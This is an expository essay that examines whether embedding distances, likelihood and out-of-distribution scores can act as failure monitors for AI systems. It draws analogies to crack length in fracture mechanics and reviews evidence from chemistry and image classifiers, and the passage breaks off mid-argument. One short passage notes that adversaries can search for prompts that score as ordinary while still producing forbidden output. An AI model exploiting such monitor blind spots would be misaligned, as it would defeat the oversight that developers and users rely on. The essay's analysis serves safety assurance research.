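# Whether learned embedding distances can measure how close an AI system is to failure

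## What a measure of nearness to failure would have to do

A cracked metal plate is a standard example of a system whose nearness to failure engineers can measure. Under load, stress concentrates at the tip of the crack. Engineers sum it up in one number, the stress intensity factor

K = Yσ√(πa),

where σ is the stress on the plate as a whole, a is the size of the crack, and Y is a correction of about 1 for the shape of the crack and the plate. When K reaches the material's fracture toughness, a value that laboratories find by breaking specimens, the crack runs and the plate breaks. For a crack in the middle of a wide plate, Y equals 1 and a stands for half the crack's length, as Roylance explains in *Introduction to Fracture Mechanics* (2001).

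At a stress of 200 megapascals (MPa) and a = 2 mm, K = 200 × √(π × 0.002) ≈ 15.9 MPa√m. If the toughness is 30 MPa√m, the critical value of a is (30/200)²/π ≈ 0.0072 m, or 7.2 mm, so the crack can grow about 5.2 mm more at each end before the material fractures. An inspector can check that with a gauge, and the formula also applies to other materials. Roylance lists a toughness of 0.7 MPa√m for glass and 150 MPa√m for a steel alloy, so at the same stress the critical size would be about four thousandths of a millimetre in glass and 18 cm in the steel.

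Large language models, the neural networks that generate text from a prompt, also fail when they give false answers, write code that does not work, or help with requests they should refuse. There is no agreed measure of how close a prompt brings a model to failure. Researchers have proposed using distances between the lists of numbers that a network computes internally, the probability a model gives to a text, or detectors for unusual inputs. Whether any of these can indicate nearness to failure, as crack length does for a plate, depends on what it measures, and explaining that requires some definitions.

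### Distances between texts

Mathematicians call a function d a metric if it meets three conditions. The distance d(x, y) is zero when x and y are identical and positive otherwise. It is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). Going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly, so d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

Text has plenty of metrics. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, counted in characters or in words. It meets all three conditions. It also misorders meaning, as some harmless sentences show:

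| Starting sentence | Small edit, different meaning | Larger edit, same meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop is open on Sunday | The shop is not open on Sunday (1 word) | On Sunday the shop is open (4 words) |
| The bridge carries 10 tonnes | The bridge carries 40 tonnes (1 character) | The bridge carries ten tonnes (3 characters) |
| The nurse called the doctor | The doctor called the nurse (2 words) | It was the nurse who called the doctor (3 words) |

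Some technical work does not clearly separate differences in text from differences in meaning. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) gives Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ, as an example of a semantic distance. By that count, the 10-tonne bridge and the 40-tonne bridge are again one step apart. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) uses separate symbols for Hamming, Levenshtein and semantic distance, which seems safer.

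### Distances between representations

The obvious place to look for a distance in meaning is inside the network. At each layer a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training tends to put words with similar uses near each other. A learned distance is any distance computed between such points.

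The most familiar distance is Euclidean, √(Σᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)²), which puts the points (3, 4) and (6, 8) 5 apart. Cosine distance, 1 − (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), is also widely used, but it is not a metric. It depends only on direction, so it is 0 for these two points, which breaks the first condition because the points are different. It also breaks the detour rule. For directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, the two 45° steps add up to about 0.59, while the direct distance from 0° to 90° is 1.

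People often want to know how far a new input lies from a reference set, which usually holds training data or inputs known to be good. The k-nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new input to the k-th closest member of that set. If the three closest members are at distances 1, 2 and 9, the distance for k = 2 is 2. Choosing k above 1 keeps a single stray member from making a strange input look familiar.

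Mahalanobis distance compares the new point z with the mean μ of a group and scales each direction by how much the group varies along it:

√((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where S is the group's covariance matrix, the table of how its coordinates vary separately and together. Suppose the mean is (0, 0), the standard deviation is 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated. The point (10, 0) is farther from the mean than (0, 5) in Euclidean terms, 10 against 5. In Mahalanobis terms the order flips, to 1 against 5, because a deviation of 10 is ordinary along the first axis and a deviation of 5 is rare along the second.

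Likelihood needs no geometry. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the likelihood of the text. Long texts always have small likelihoods, so practitioners average over the n tokens and report perplexity:

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

If a two-token text has probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

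### Scores and how to grade them

An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a model trained on photographs of dogs. An OOD score is a number that is meant to be higher for such inputs. Distances to a reference set and perplexity can both be used as OOD scores. A threshold turns the score into a detector. If the threshold is just above 95% of the scores for known-good inputs, the detector will flag about 5% of ordinary inputs. Another common score is the margin, the gap between the scores of the model's chosen answer and the runner-up. If the chosen answer scores 0.6 and the runner-up scores 0.3, the margin is 0.3. A small margin is the warning sign.

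Researchers most often measure how well a score separates failures from successes with AUROC, the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and two successes score 0.5 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers on OOD detection instead use AUROC to measure how well a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. A detector can do this well and still rank failures poorly.

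When failure comes in degrees, Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. Suppose four prompts, in order of distance, have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 30% and 5%. The rankings agree except that the last two are swapped, and the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each prompt, gives 0.8. Replacing 30% with 90% would not change the result. Both statistics measure only ordering, so even a perfect value doesn't show how much room remains, which the plate's inspector can read from the gauge.

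### Three quantities that look like one

"Far from normal", "close to failing" and "likely to fail" sound interchangeable. They name different quantities.

An input's distance from a reference set is the smallest distance from that input to any member of the set. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* uses this definition for language models, with the training data as the reference set. It argues that distance matters because many possible models agree on the training data but can disagree more on inputs farther from it. This argument links distance to uncertainty, not to failure, because a model can still be right on inputs where the training data doesn't determine its answer.

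In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) define the distance from a starting prompt t to the nearest failing input as the minimum of d(x, t) over all inputs x on which the model fails. They estimated this distance on 900 Java programming tasks. For each task, they generated paraphrases by swapping words for near neighbours in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. They sorted the paraphrases by distance from the original prompt and queried the model in that order until its code behaved differently from the code it wrote for the original. On average, replacing two or three words was enough. The method matters more than this number because the models tested, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, have long been superseded.

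The method counts a departure from the earlier output as a failure, but some of the word swaps changed the task itself, so different code may have been the right response. The result is also only an upper limit on the distance to failure, because the search tried only word swaps and a failing prompt of some other kind could be closer. The search took around 14 or 15 queries per task, and it finds failure by causing it, more like loading a plate until it breaks than measuring a crack in it.

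Then there is the probability of failure, which depends on how people use the system. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define it for image classifiers as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability density of x in actual use. Language models add a source of chance, since the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises safety tests for sampling only one output per prompt, and argues that even hundreds are probably too few to establish how prone a model is to misbehave. The arithmetic supports this. If a prompt triggers bad behaviour once in 10,000 outputs, 300 samples have about a 3% chance of containing a single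 case.

A toy system shows how weakly distance from the reference set, distance to the nearest failure and probability of failure can be related. Its inputs are whole numbers, its reference set is its training data, the numbers from 1 to 100, and it fails on 37 and on everything above 500. The input 38 is at distance 0 from the reference set and distance 1 from a failure. The input 300 is 200 away from the reference set and 201 away from the nearest failure. If users pick numbers from 1 to 100 at random, the probability of failure is 1%. If they pick only even numbers from that range, the probability drops to zero, although all the distances stay the same.

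The crack in the plate can only lengthen. As it does, its distance from the intact state (now 2 mm) increases, its distance from fracture (now 5.2 mm) decreases by the same amount, and it becomes more likely to fail at the next heavy load. A prompt can change in countless directions, so moving it further from its starting point doesn't necessarily bring it closer to failure by the same amount.

### Five requirements

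For a learned distance, a likelihood or an OOD score to play the part of crack length, it would have to meet five requirements.

1. It rises with failure. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design* justifies the use of cracks as the measure of fatigue damage on this ground: the load a part can carry falls steadily as the crack grows. For the plate above it falls from about 378 MPa at 2 mm to 268 MPa at 4 mm and 200 MPa at 7.2 mm. A score for prompts may be noisier than that, but higher scores should go with more failure across the whole range, including the middle.

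2. It does not hang on arbitrary choices. Inches and millimetres put cracks in the same order. In the experiments of Paul and colleagues, Gemini Pro came out as the most robust model on nearly every measure of similarity, but Codex overtook it on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. A model trained to judge sentence similarity separated Gemini Pro from the other three with statistical confidence. Word-level edit distance could not separate any of the four. Learned distances bring a further choice, since the same network can have its representations written in different coordinates.

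3. It registers the differences that matter. The "not" in the shop's opening hours has to count for more than the word order. Learned distances do not guarantee this. Among the nearest GloVe neighbours of "character" are "protagonist" and "portrayed", which is reasonable for novels and useless for a task about replacing a character in a string. In the extreme case, which researchers call feature collapse, a network maps different inputs to nearly the same representation, and no distance computed afterwards can recover the difference.

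4. It transfers to kinds of failure not yet seen. The Comet airliners of the early 1950s are a caution even for metal. By Roylance's calculation, a crack in the fuselage skin became critical at 2.62 inches, long enough for routine inspection to catch it first. But the cracks started at rivet holes near the windows, and when one reached a window, the opening in effect added its own width to the crack. Fracture mechanics could explain this once investigators knew where to look. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on a model's representations to recognise known failures, comes with no theory that would extend it to a new kind.

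5. It holds when inputs are selected to cause failure. Snow does not adapt to a car's camera, as Lohn points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), whereas people who attack a system do adapt. Someone who can query a model many times can search for prompts that score as ordinary and still produce the forbidden output. An AUROC computed on naturally occurring prompts averages over cases that such a person would never bother to send.

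### Why safety cases need such a measure

Demand for such a measure comes largely from people who have to argue that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them. The paper criticises the AI versions for relying on tests at the point of release, whereas aerospace safety cases are based on decisions made throughout development.

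Test results also apply only to the specific values tested, as Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) observe of ordinary software. For one class of program, they address this by adding an analysis showing that the output is monotonic. For example, if a function is proved to always rise, and in tests it gives 3 at an input of 10 and 5 at an input of 20, then every input in between must give an output between 3 and 5.

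Prompts offer no such interval. Lee, Zhu and colleagues write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that traditional safety cases assume that the same inputs produce the same outputs and that engineers understand the components. They contrast this with generative models, whose behaviour varies with the prompt. Nuclear regulators can ask for a calculated core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year because the calculation rests on reactor physics. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* argues that AI does not yet have a comparable science to build on.

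Dong and colleagues come closest to estimating failure for inputs that lie between the tested ones. They divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer, estimate how often the classifier errs in each cell, and weight the cells by how often real use falls in them. In their demonstration, the inputs are points in a unit square. They made the cells 0.004 wide because the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart. This gave 62,500 cells and an estimated failure rate of 0.49% per input. The same classifier got 1.8% of held-out test points wrong, so the estimate looks optimistic. One likely reason is that, for cells with no data, they used the classifier's own majority vote as the right answer.

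The number of cells also grows exponentially with dimension. At 250 cells per side, three dimensions need 15.6 million cells and ten need about 10²⁴. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the operational profile for images in a compressed space learned by a neural network. Their safety argument already depended partly on a learned representation, though only for small image classifiers.

The same construction fails for text under edit distance. Inserting one "not" can reverse the right answer, so a cell small enough to be safe holds a single sentence, and the test results again apply only to the inputs tested. A learned distance would have to place "open" and "not open" far apart while keeping paraphrases close together, and the argument would still need a limit on how fast the model's behaviour can change with that distance. Lohn doubts that numerical distances will be the most useful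 ones for certifying AI. He suggests that certifiers may have to settle for grades such as "near-distribution" and "far OOD", each with its own acceptable failure rate. Someone would still have to decide which grade a given prompt belongs to.

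## The case that learned distances track failure

Training a network to predict something changes how far apart it places different inputs. The network has to preserve differences that affect the prediction through to its last layer, but it can shrink the rest. For instance, a network that learns to tell whether a shop is open has to keep "open" and "not open" apart but can ignore word order.

*A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery* (Janet, Duan and colleagues, 2019) measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's last hidden layer. It argues that this distance "naturally ignores distances corresponding to features to which the model prediction is insensitive". *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification* makes the same argument for networks that read molecules as graphs, provided that the model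 has extracted the features that matter for the task. If it has, an input far from all the training data differs from that data in ways that matter, and few examples constrain the model's answer, while an input close to the training data resembles cases the model has already fitted.

### What smoothness would guarantee

The argument can be made exact. Let p(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x, and suppose that p changes by at most L per unit of distance:

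|p(x) − p(x')| ≤ L·d(x, x') for every pair of inputs.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It follows at once that

p(x) ≤ p(x') + L·d(x, x'),

so a test at x' also limits the failure rate of inputs that nobody has tested. If the system fails 1% of the time at x' and L is 2, a new input at distance 0.05 fails at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.05 = 11% of the time. If users can tolerate 5%, the largest acceptable distance is (0.05 − 0.01)/2 = 0.02. That number would do for a prompt what the critical crack length does for a plate. More tests help, because the lowest bound applies. A second tested input with a 3% failure rate, at distance 0.01 from the new one, brings the limit down from 11% to 5%.

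How useful the bound is depends on L. If two inputs lie 0.02 apart, and the system always succeeds on one and always fails on the other, then L × 0.02 must be at least 1, so L is at least 50. With L at 50, the bound around a tested input that never fails stays under 5% only within a distance of 0.001. It reaches 50% at 0.01 and 100% at 0.02, and from there it rules nothing out. A single such pair forces L to be at least 50 for the whole space. Further testing can only raise the estimate of L, and a pair that requires a higher L may always lie between the tested ones. Engineers could use a separate L for each region, but they would still have to show that no pair inside the region requires a higher one.

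The network itself supplies part of what the bound needs. In many networks the last step is linear: the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer. If w is the list of weights and d is Euclidean distance in that layer, two predictions can differ by at most ‖w‖·d. But an error is the gap between a prediction and the true value y, so the bound on the error has a further term:

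error(x) ≤ error(x') + ‖w‖·d(x, x') + |y(x) − y(x')|.

Training keeps the error at x' small, and the weights limit how much the prediction can change between x' and x. Nothing in the network limits how far apart the true values at those points are. Suppose the error at x' is 0.1, the weights have size 2 and the distance is 0.05, so the prediction can change by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. If the true values are equal, the error at x is at most 0.2. If they differ by 1.5, the error at x is at least 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the prediction is bad because x is so close to a well-fitted example. The case for learned distances therefore depends on the true values, as well as the model's predictions, varying smoothly across the learned space. Whether they do is an empirical question, and some of the most detailed answers come from chemistry.

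### The record in chemistry and materials

Chemists have long used a related idea, the applicability domain, which is the region of inputs where a model's predictions are reliable enough to use. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) connects this domain with distance from the training set and warns that the distance is meaningful only if people choose the features and the distance measure carefully. Janet and colleagues instead measured distance using features that the network had learned.

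Researchers trained a network on 1,901 calculated energies of metal complexes, which consist of a central metal atom surrounded by other atoms or molecules. Each value is the difference in energy between two arrangements of the metal's electrons. They then tested the network on 116 complexes known from experiments, chosen because they were unlike the training data. The average error rose from 1.5 to 8.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), but errors varied widely. For 24 of the complexes the error was no larger than the training average, and for 12 it was above 20 kcal/mol.

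Distance helped Janet and colleagues pick out the complexes with smaller errors. Using distance in the original chemical features, they could keep 64 complexes with an average error below 6 kcal/mol, but no cutoff brought the average below 5. Using latent distance (the distance in the last hidden layer), they could keep 76 complexes with an average error below 6, or about 30 with an average error of 3.

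A distance has no units of energy, so they also fitted a conversion from distance to expected error. They treated the error at distance d as normally distributed with variance σ₁² + σ₂²d, and chose the two constants using about 20 of the test complexes. With σ₁² = 64 and σ₂² = 36, for instance, the standard deviation would be 8 kcal/mol at distance 0 and 10 at distance 1. They compared these error estimates with those from an ensemble (ten networks whose disagreement serves as the error estimate) and from dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. They repeated the comparison with the ensemble on 127,000 small organic molecules. If errors are normal and the estimates are right, 68% of errors should fall within one estimated standard deviation and 95% within two.

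| Error estimate | Metal complexes, within one / two standard deviations | Organic molecules, within one / two standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent distance, after fitting | 77% / 92% | 77% / 95% |
| Ensemble of ten | 44% / 77% | 44% / 72% |
| Dropout | 37% / 66% | not tested |

This is a good result for a method that needs only one trained network, though the table's comparison somewhat favors it, because latent distance was fitted using some of the test answers while the ensemble's spread was left uncorrected. On the metal complexes, latent distance correlated with the size of the error only about as strongly as the other two estimates did. Its advantage was clearest when the tolerance for error was low. At an average error of 3.5 kcal/mol, the chemists could keep more than 4,200 of the organic molecules using latent distance, compared with 74 using the ensemble. Latent distance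 also missed some failures altogether. For one manganese complex, the network was wrong by 31.9 kcal/mol, but latent distance implied an error of 9.4. The ensemble and dropout implied even smaller errors.

The assumption of normal errors is not essential. Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, dropped it for networks that compute the energy of a group of atoms. Their method has three steps:

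1. Set aside some molecules with known errors, and divide each error by the molecule's latent distance from the training data.
2. Find the ratio q that, say, 90% of these molecules do not exceed.
3. Give each new molecule an error bar of q times its distance.

If q is 4 millielectronvolts (meV) per unit, a molecule at distance 3 gets an error bar of ±12 meV. The ratio q plays the same role as L in the smoothness bound, but it only has to hold for 90% of molecules, not all of them, so one steep pair no longer ruins it. But the guarantee covers only new molecules from the same distribution as the ones set aside.

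Within that distribution, error bars based on latent distance that were meant to cover 68% and 95% of cases covered 65% and 95%, while those from an ensemble of four networks covered 55% and 83%. Good coverage alone is little evidence for the learned distance, because conformal prediction gives correct coverage for any score, even a useless one. Distance in the original features did just as well, at 66% and 95%. The evidence for the learned distance is that its error bars were narrower at 99% confidence, averaging 147 meV compared with 202 meV for the original features. At 68% confidence there was no real difference in width.

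A more recent test covers much of the periodic table. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, score every atom in a simulation by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster of training atoms of the same element. They divide this distance by a threshold near the upper end of the distances in that cluster, so a grade above 1 means the atom's surroundings are unusual. Between 2% and 5% of training atoms have grades above 1. They trained models on 30,000 structures and checked how well several scores ranked the errors in the predicted forces, on held-out structures from the same data set and on structures from a different one. The figures below are Spearman correlations, calculated after averaging each single-model grade and the ensemble's spread over neighbouring atoms.

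| Score | Same data set | Different data set | Flags atoms pulled apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.59 | yes |
| Distance in a wider representation | 0.51 | 0.65 | no |
| The same, with lengths normalized | 0.50 | 0.62 | yes |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.69 | 0.80 | yes |

The correlations are moderate, and the ensemble outperforms every distance. But a distance adds only a few percent to the compute one model uses, whereas an ensemble of three uses the compute of three models.

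The results for different layers are a problem for the argument that training discards only what doesn't matter. The last hidden layer, which Janet and colleagues used, did worst. In this architecture, everything in that layer depends on only 17 numbers, but it takes 18 to describe how seven neighbours are arranged around an atom. Different surroundings can therefore end up at the same point, which is a case of feature collapse. The wider representation ranked errors best among the distances, but it failed a basic check in which researchers pulled the atoms apart. Its values shrank towards zero, which was well inside the range of the training data, so a nearly isolated atom looked ordinary. Lysogorskiy and colleagues chose the normalized version, which avoids that mistake but has a slightly lower correlation with error.

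In practice, people often want a yes or no answer. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, estimate how densely the training data fill each part of the feature space. Their dissimilarity score is 1 minus the ratio of the density at the new point to the highest density in the training data, so it is 0 where the data are densest and 1 where there are none nearby. They tested it on five data sets, including steel strengths and superconductor critical temperatures, with four kinds of model on each. They counted a prediction as out of domain if its error was at least as large as the average error from always guessing the mean.

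When they grouped predictions by dissimilarity, the best threshold separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. But each combination had only ten groups, and they chose the threshold on those same groups, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting. For individual predictions, they report F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.95. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted predictions that are good, with recall, the share of good predictions that the method accepts.

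These F1 scores overstate how well the thresholds separate good predictions from bad ones. For steel strength with a random forest (a model made of many decision trees), 64% of all predictions were good. Accepting every prediction would give a precision of 0.64, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.64/1.64 = 0.78, which is the reported score. In seven of the 20 combinations, the "best" threshold accepts nearly every prediction. Over the full range of thresholds, the dissimilarity score beat the baseline in all 20 combinations, by margins from small to large, so it carries information about error even where no single threshold uses it well. However, the score measures distance in features that people chose, not in a learned representation. Schultz and colleagues suggest using learned representations to extend the method to text and images, but have not tried it.

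### Distance and the visual cortex

Outside chemistry, a study of monkeys' brains gives some of the clearest support. For *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of seven macaques over 109 sessions, using 8,233 different images. They fed these images to networks pretrained on large image collections, and fitted a linear model to predict the neurons' responses from each network's representations. They then tested the linear models on images unlike those used for fitting, such as the most colourful quarter. Performance dropped to between 20% and 66% of its usual level when they held out images at the high end of a property such as colour saturation or contrast.

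To explain the drops, they measured each test image's cosine distance to the closest training image and averaged this over the test set. In one experiment they built the test sets by distance, holding out the images farthest from a randomly chosen one. The Spearman correlation between average distance and performance was −0.49. In the other they held out images by hue, saturation, contrast, brightness or colour temperature, and the correlation was −0.45. The second result is more persuasive because they didn't use the distance to build those test sets. This average distance also did better than two standard statistical measures of how far two data sets differ.

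However, each data point in these correlations is a whole test set. The study shows that, on average, a model does worse on sets of images that lie farther away. It doesn't show that distance can identify which images in a set the model will get wrong, and a monitor that judges one prompt at a time needs that ability.

### Where the bound breaks

*Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) defines an activity cliff in medicinal chemistry as a pair of small molecules that are very similar in structure but differ unexpectedly in how strongly they bind to a target, such as the blood-clotting protein factor Xa. These cliffs are real examples of the steep pairs in the smoothness bound. The thesis also describes two earlier studies in which prediction methods did markedly worse on molecules that form many cliffs. Deep networks also did worse, and simpler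 methods outperformed them on these molecules.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, built a test around such pairs by arranging the data so that test molecules had close relatives in the training set with very different values. Their cleanest results are for lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat instead of water. Across five models, the average error on the quarter of test molecules with the most severe cliffs was 1.37 to 1.79 times the error on the quarter with the mildest. A molecule's error was almost unrelated to its similarity to the nearest training molecule, with correlations ranging from −0.009 to −0.105.

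The results for other properties are less convincing. In the large set of quantum-chemical data, the error ratio reaches 2.60, but the "cliff" pairs have an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are hardly neighbours. FreeSolv, a small data set on how molecules dissolve in water, shows no clear pattern. Even for lipophilicity, the errors were limited. The models were usually right about which molecule of a cliff pair had the higher value, and their average error on the worst quarter was between 0.59 and 0.69, compared with differences of about 1.7 to 2.1 within the pairs.

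These similarities come from fingerprints, which list the substructures a molecule contains. *GraphCliff* (2025) found that learned distances tended to be less informative than fingerprints for cliff pairs, although a defender of learned distances could expect training to pull those pairs apart. Fingerprint similarities for cliff pairs ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0, while similarities in the representations of two trained networks clustered between about 0.9 and 1.0. The paper attributes this to a smoothing effect, in which training a network to predict a number draws similar molecules together.

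It might still be possible to map the steep regions in advance. Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, analysed 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by one small modification. A model trained on them ranked the most cliff-prone position on a molecule, where small changes matter most, first 53% of the time, compared with 27% for guessing. Predictions of which modification to make there were much worse, with a Spearman correlation of 0.27, which fell to −0.31 for molecules with an unfamiliar core structure.

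Far from the training data, a learned distance can show that an input is unfamiliar without showing how large the error will be. In the conformal study, Hu and colleagues also trained a network on molecules without fluorine and tested it on molecules that contain it. The distances averaged 13.85 for the fluorine molecules and 3.78 for the others, which made the error bars more than three times as wide. But the errors grew even more, and error bars meant to cover 90% of cases covered 26%. A simple cutoff on distance separated most of the two groups, although the researchers caution that this may not work in general. The atom-by-atom grade also becomes less reliable far from the training data. On the unfamiliar data set, the typical force error rose steadily with the grade over a range that held 83% of the atoms, compared with more than 99.9% on the familiar one.

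### What the successes have in common

Each network in these studies had one fixed task. The space that Janet and colleagues used was learned entirely by predicting one energy, and a distance that works for that energy may not work for solubility. A language model uses its representations for whatever task it is prompted to do. Researchers still apply the same reasoning to language models, for example to false answers and to misbehaviour that spreads after fine-tuning.

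The error was also a number, so nobody had to argue about what counted as a failure, and a slightly larger distance could go with a slightly larger error. Answers that are simply right or wrong are harder for a score to track, because the outcome can flip between one input and the next. Janet and colleagues found, in a brief check on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, that misclassified images lay at higher latent distances, so distance can track failure even without a numerical error. But those are simple benchmarks with one right label per picture.

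Janet and colleagues picked complexes unlike the training data, and the macaque study held out images with unusual colours or contrast. Neither set of inputs was chosen to make the model fail, and both covered a wide range of distances, which makes distance most likely to track error. The lipophilicity test instead used molecules chosen because their values contradicted those of their neighbours, and there being close to the training data did almost nothing to prevent errors.

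## The case that distance and failure are different quantities

Some researchers would not be surprised by the result of the lipophilicity test. They think that a learned distance or an OOD score measures whether an input is unusual, and that a network can be right on unusual inputs and wrong on ordinary ones.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took a network that classifies 93.7% of the test pictures correctly and brightened the pictures in steps. Their examples cover all four combinations:

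| | Network right | Network wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar (original picture) | A cat classified as a cat | A frog classified as a ship |
| Unfamiliar (brightened picture) | A very bright cat, still classified as a cat | A brightened dog classified as a plane |

A perfect OOD score would separate the rows of this table, but preventing failures requires separating the columns. The two tasks are the same only if no frogs are classified as ships and no bright cats are classified as cats.

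Using a learned distance as a failure alarm therefore assumes that unfamiliar inputs have unusual representations and that unfamiliar inputs are the ones the model gets wrong. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary representations

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute the link between distance and unfamiliarity in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network that learns to tell cars from trucks needs only the features that separate them. If a dog shares some of those features with trucks, the network may place it near trucks in the embedding, and nothing in the training discourages this. The features that show an input doesn't belong may be among those that training discards as irrelevant to the task, even though discarding irrelevant features was the case for using learned distances.

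In a small demonstration, a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then given pictures of dogs. The dogs' representations almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, a case of feature collapse. The network had no label for dogs, so it was certain to misclassify every one, yet Mahalanobis distance separated them from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

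The main experiment used four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two were ResNets, an older design, and two were vision transformers. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). Li and colleagues measured how far the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell short of 1 and looked for the causes.

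One cause is that the representations of familiar and OOD images can be indistinguishable. To estimate how much this matters, they trained a linear classifier on labeled representations of both kinds, taken from one layer of the network, and tested it on new images. A real detector has no such labels, so they treat this classifier's AUROC as a ceiling for any detector that uses the same representations. On ImageNet-OOD, even this classifier made clear mistakes. The shortfall shrinks slowly as networks grow, and it was still over 5% for the largest one they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is a bit strong, because a curved boundary or another layer might separate more of the images.

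The other cause is irrelevant features. An unusual image may stand out along only a few of a representation's many directions, while Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations along all of them. Suppose there are 100 independent directions, and an OOD input is shifted by three standard deviations along one of them. The squared distance of a familiar input averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The OOD input's squared distance averages 109, well within that spread, so the AUROC is only about 0.67. If we measured distance along the shifted direction alone, the AUROC would be about 0.97.

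To measure how much this harms detection in practice, Li and colleagues found the directions along which the familiar and OOD images together varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the transformers it brought the AUROC almost to the ceiling. But it required having the OOD images in advance, and the choice of directions didn't transfer to other datasets. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions picked with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened it for Textures and iNaturalist. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive therefore can't choose the right directions.

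Confidence scores have a similar problem. An image classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Li and colleagues set a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 66.5% of the OOD images also passed, across 14 networks and the three OOD collections. Some familiar images also get low confidence for the harmless reason that they show several objects, so more than one label fits. Confidence scores could tell such images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

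Improving a model of the training data can make its likelihoods worse at detecting OOD inputs, even though likelihood seems a more principled choice because it measures how probable an input is under the training distribution. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs come from one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly has its peak at 0, so it gives −2 the same likelihood as 2, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model with its peak far to the left gives lower likelihoods to numbers further right, and its AUROC is higher, at about 0.92.

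Most of this evidence concerns detecting unfamiliar inputs, and not all of it bears on failure. In one test, Li and colleagues used BART, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same 95% threshold, softmax confidence let through 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a data set built from image captions. The researchers count this as a detection failure. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so letting a pair through does harm only if the model gets it wrong.

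### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues attack the link between unfamiliarity and error. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

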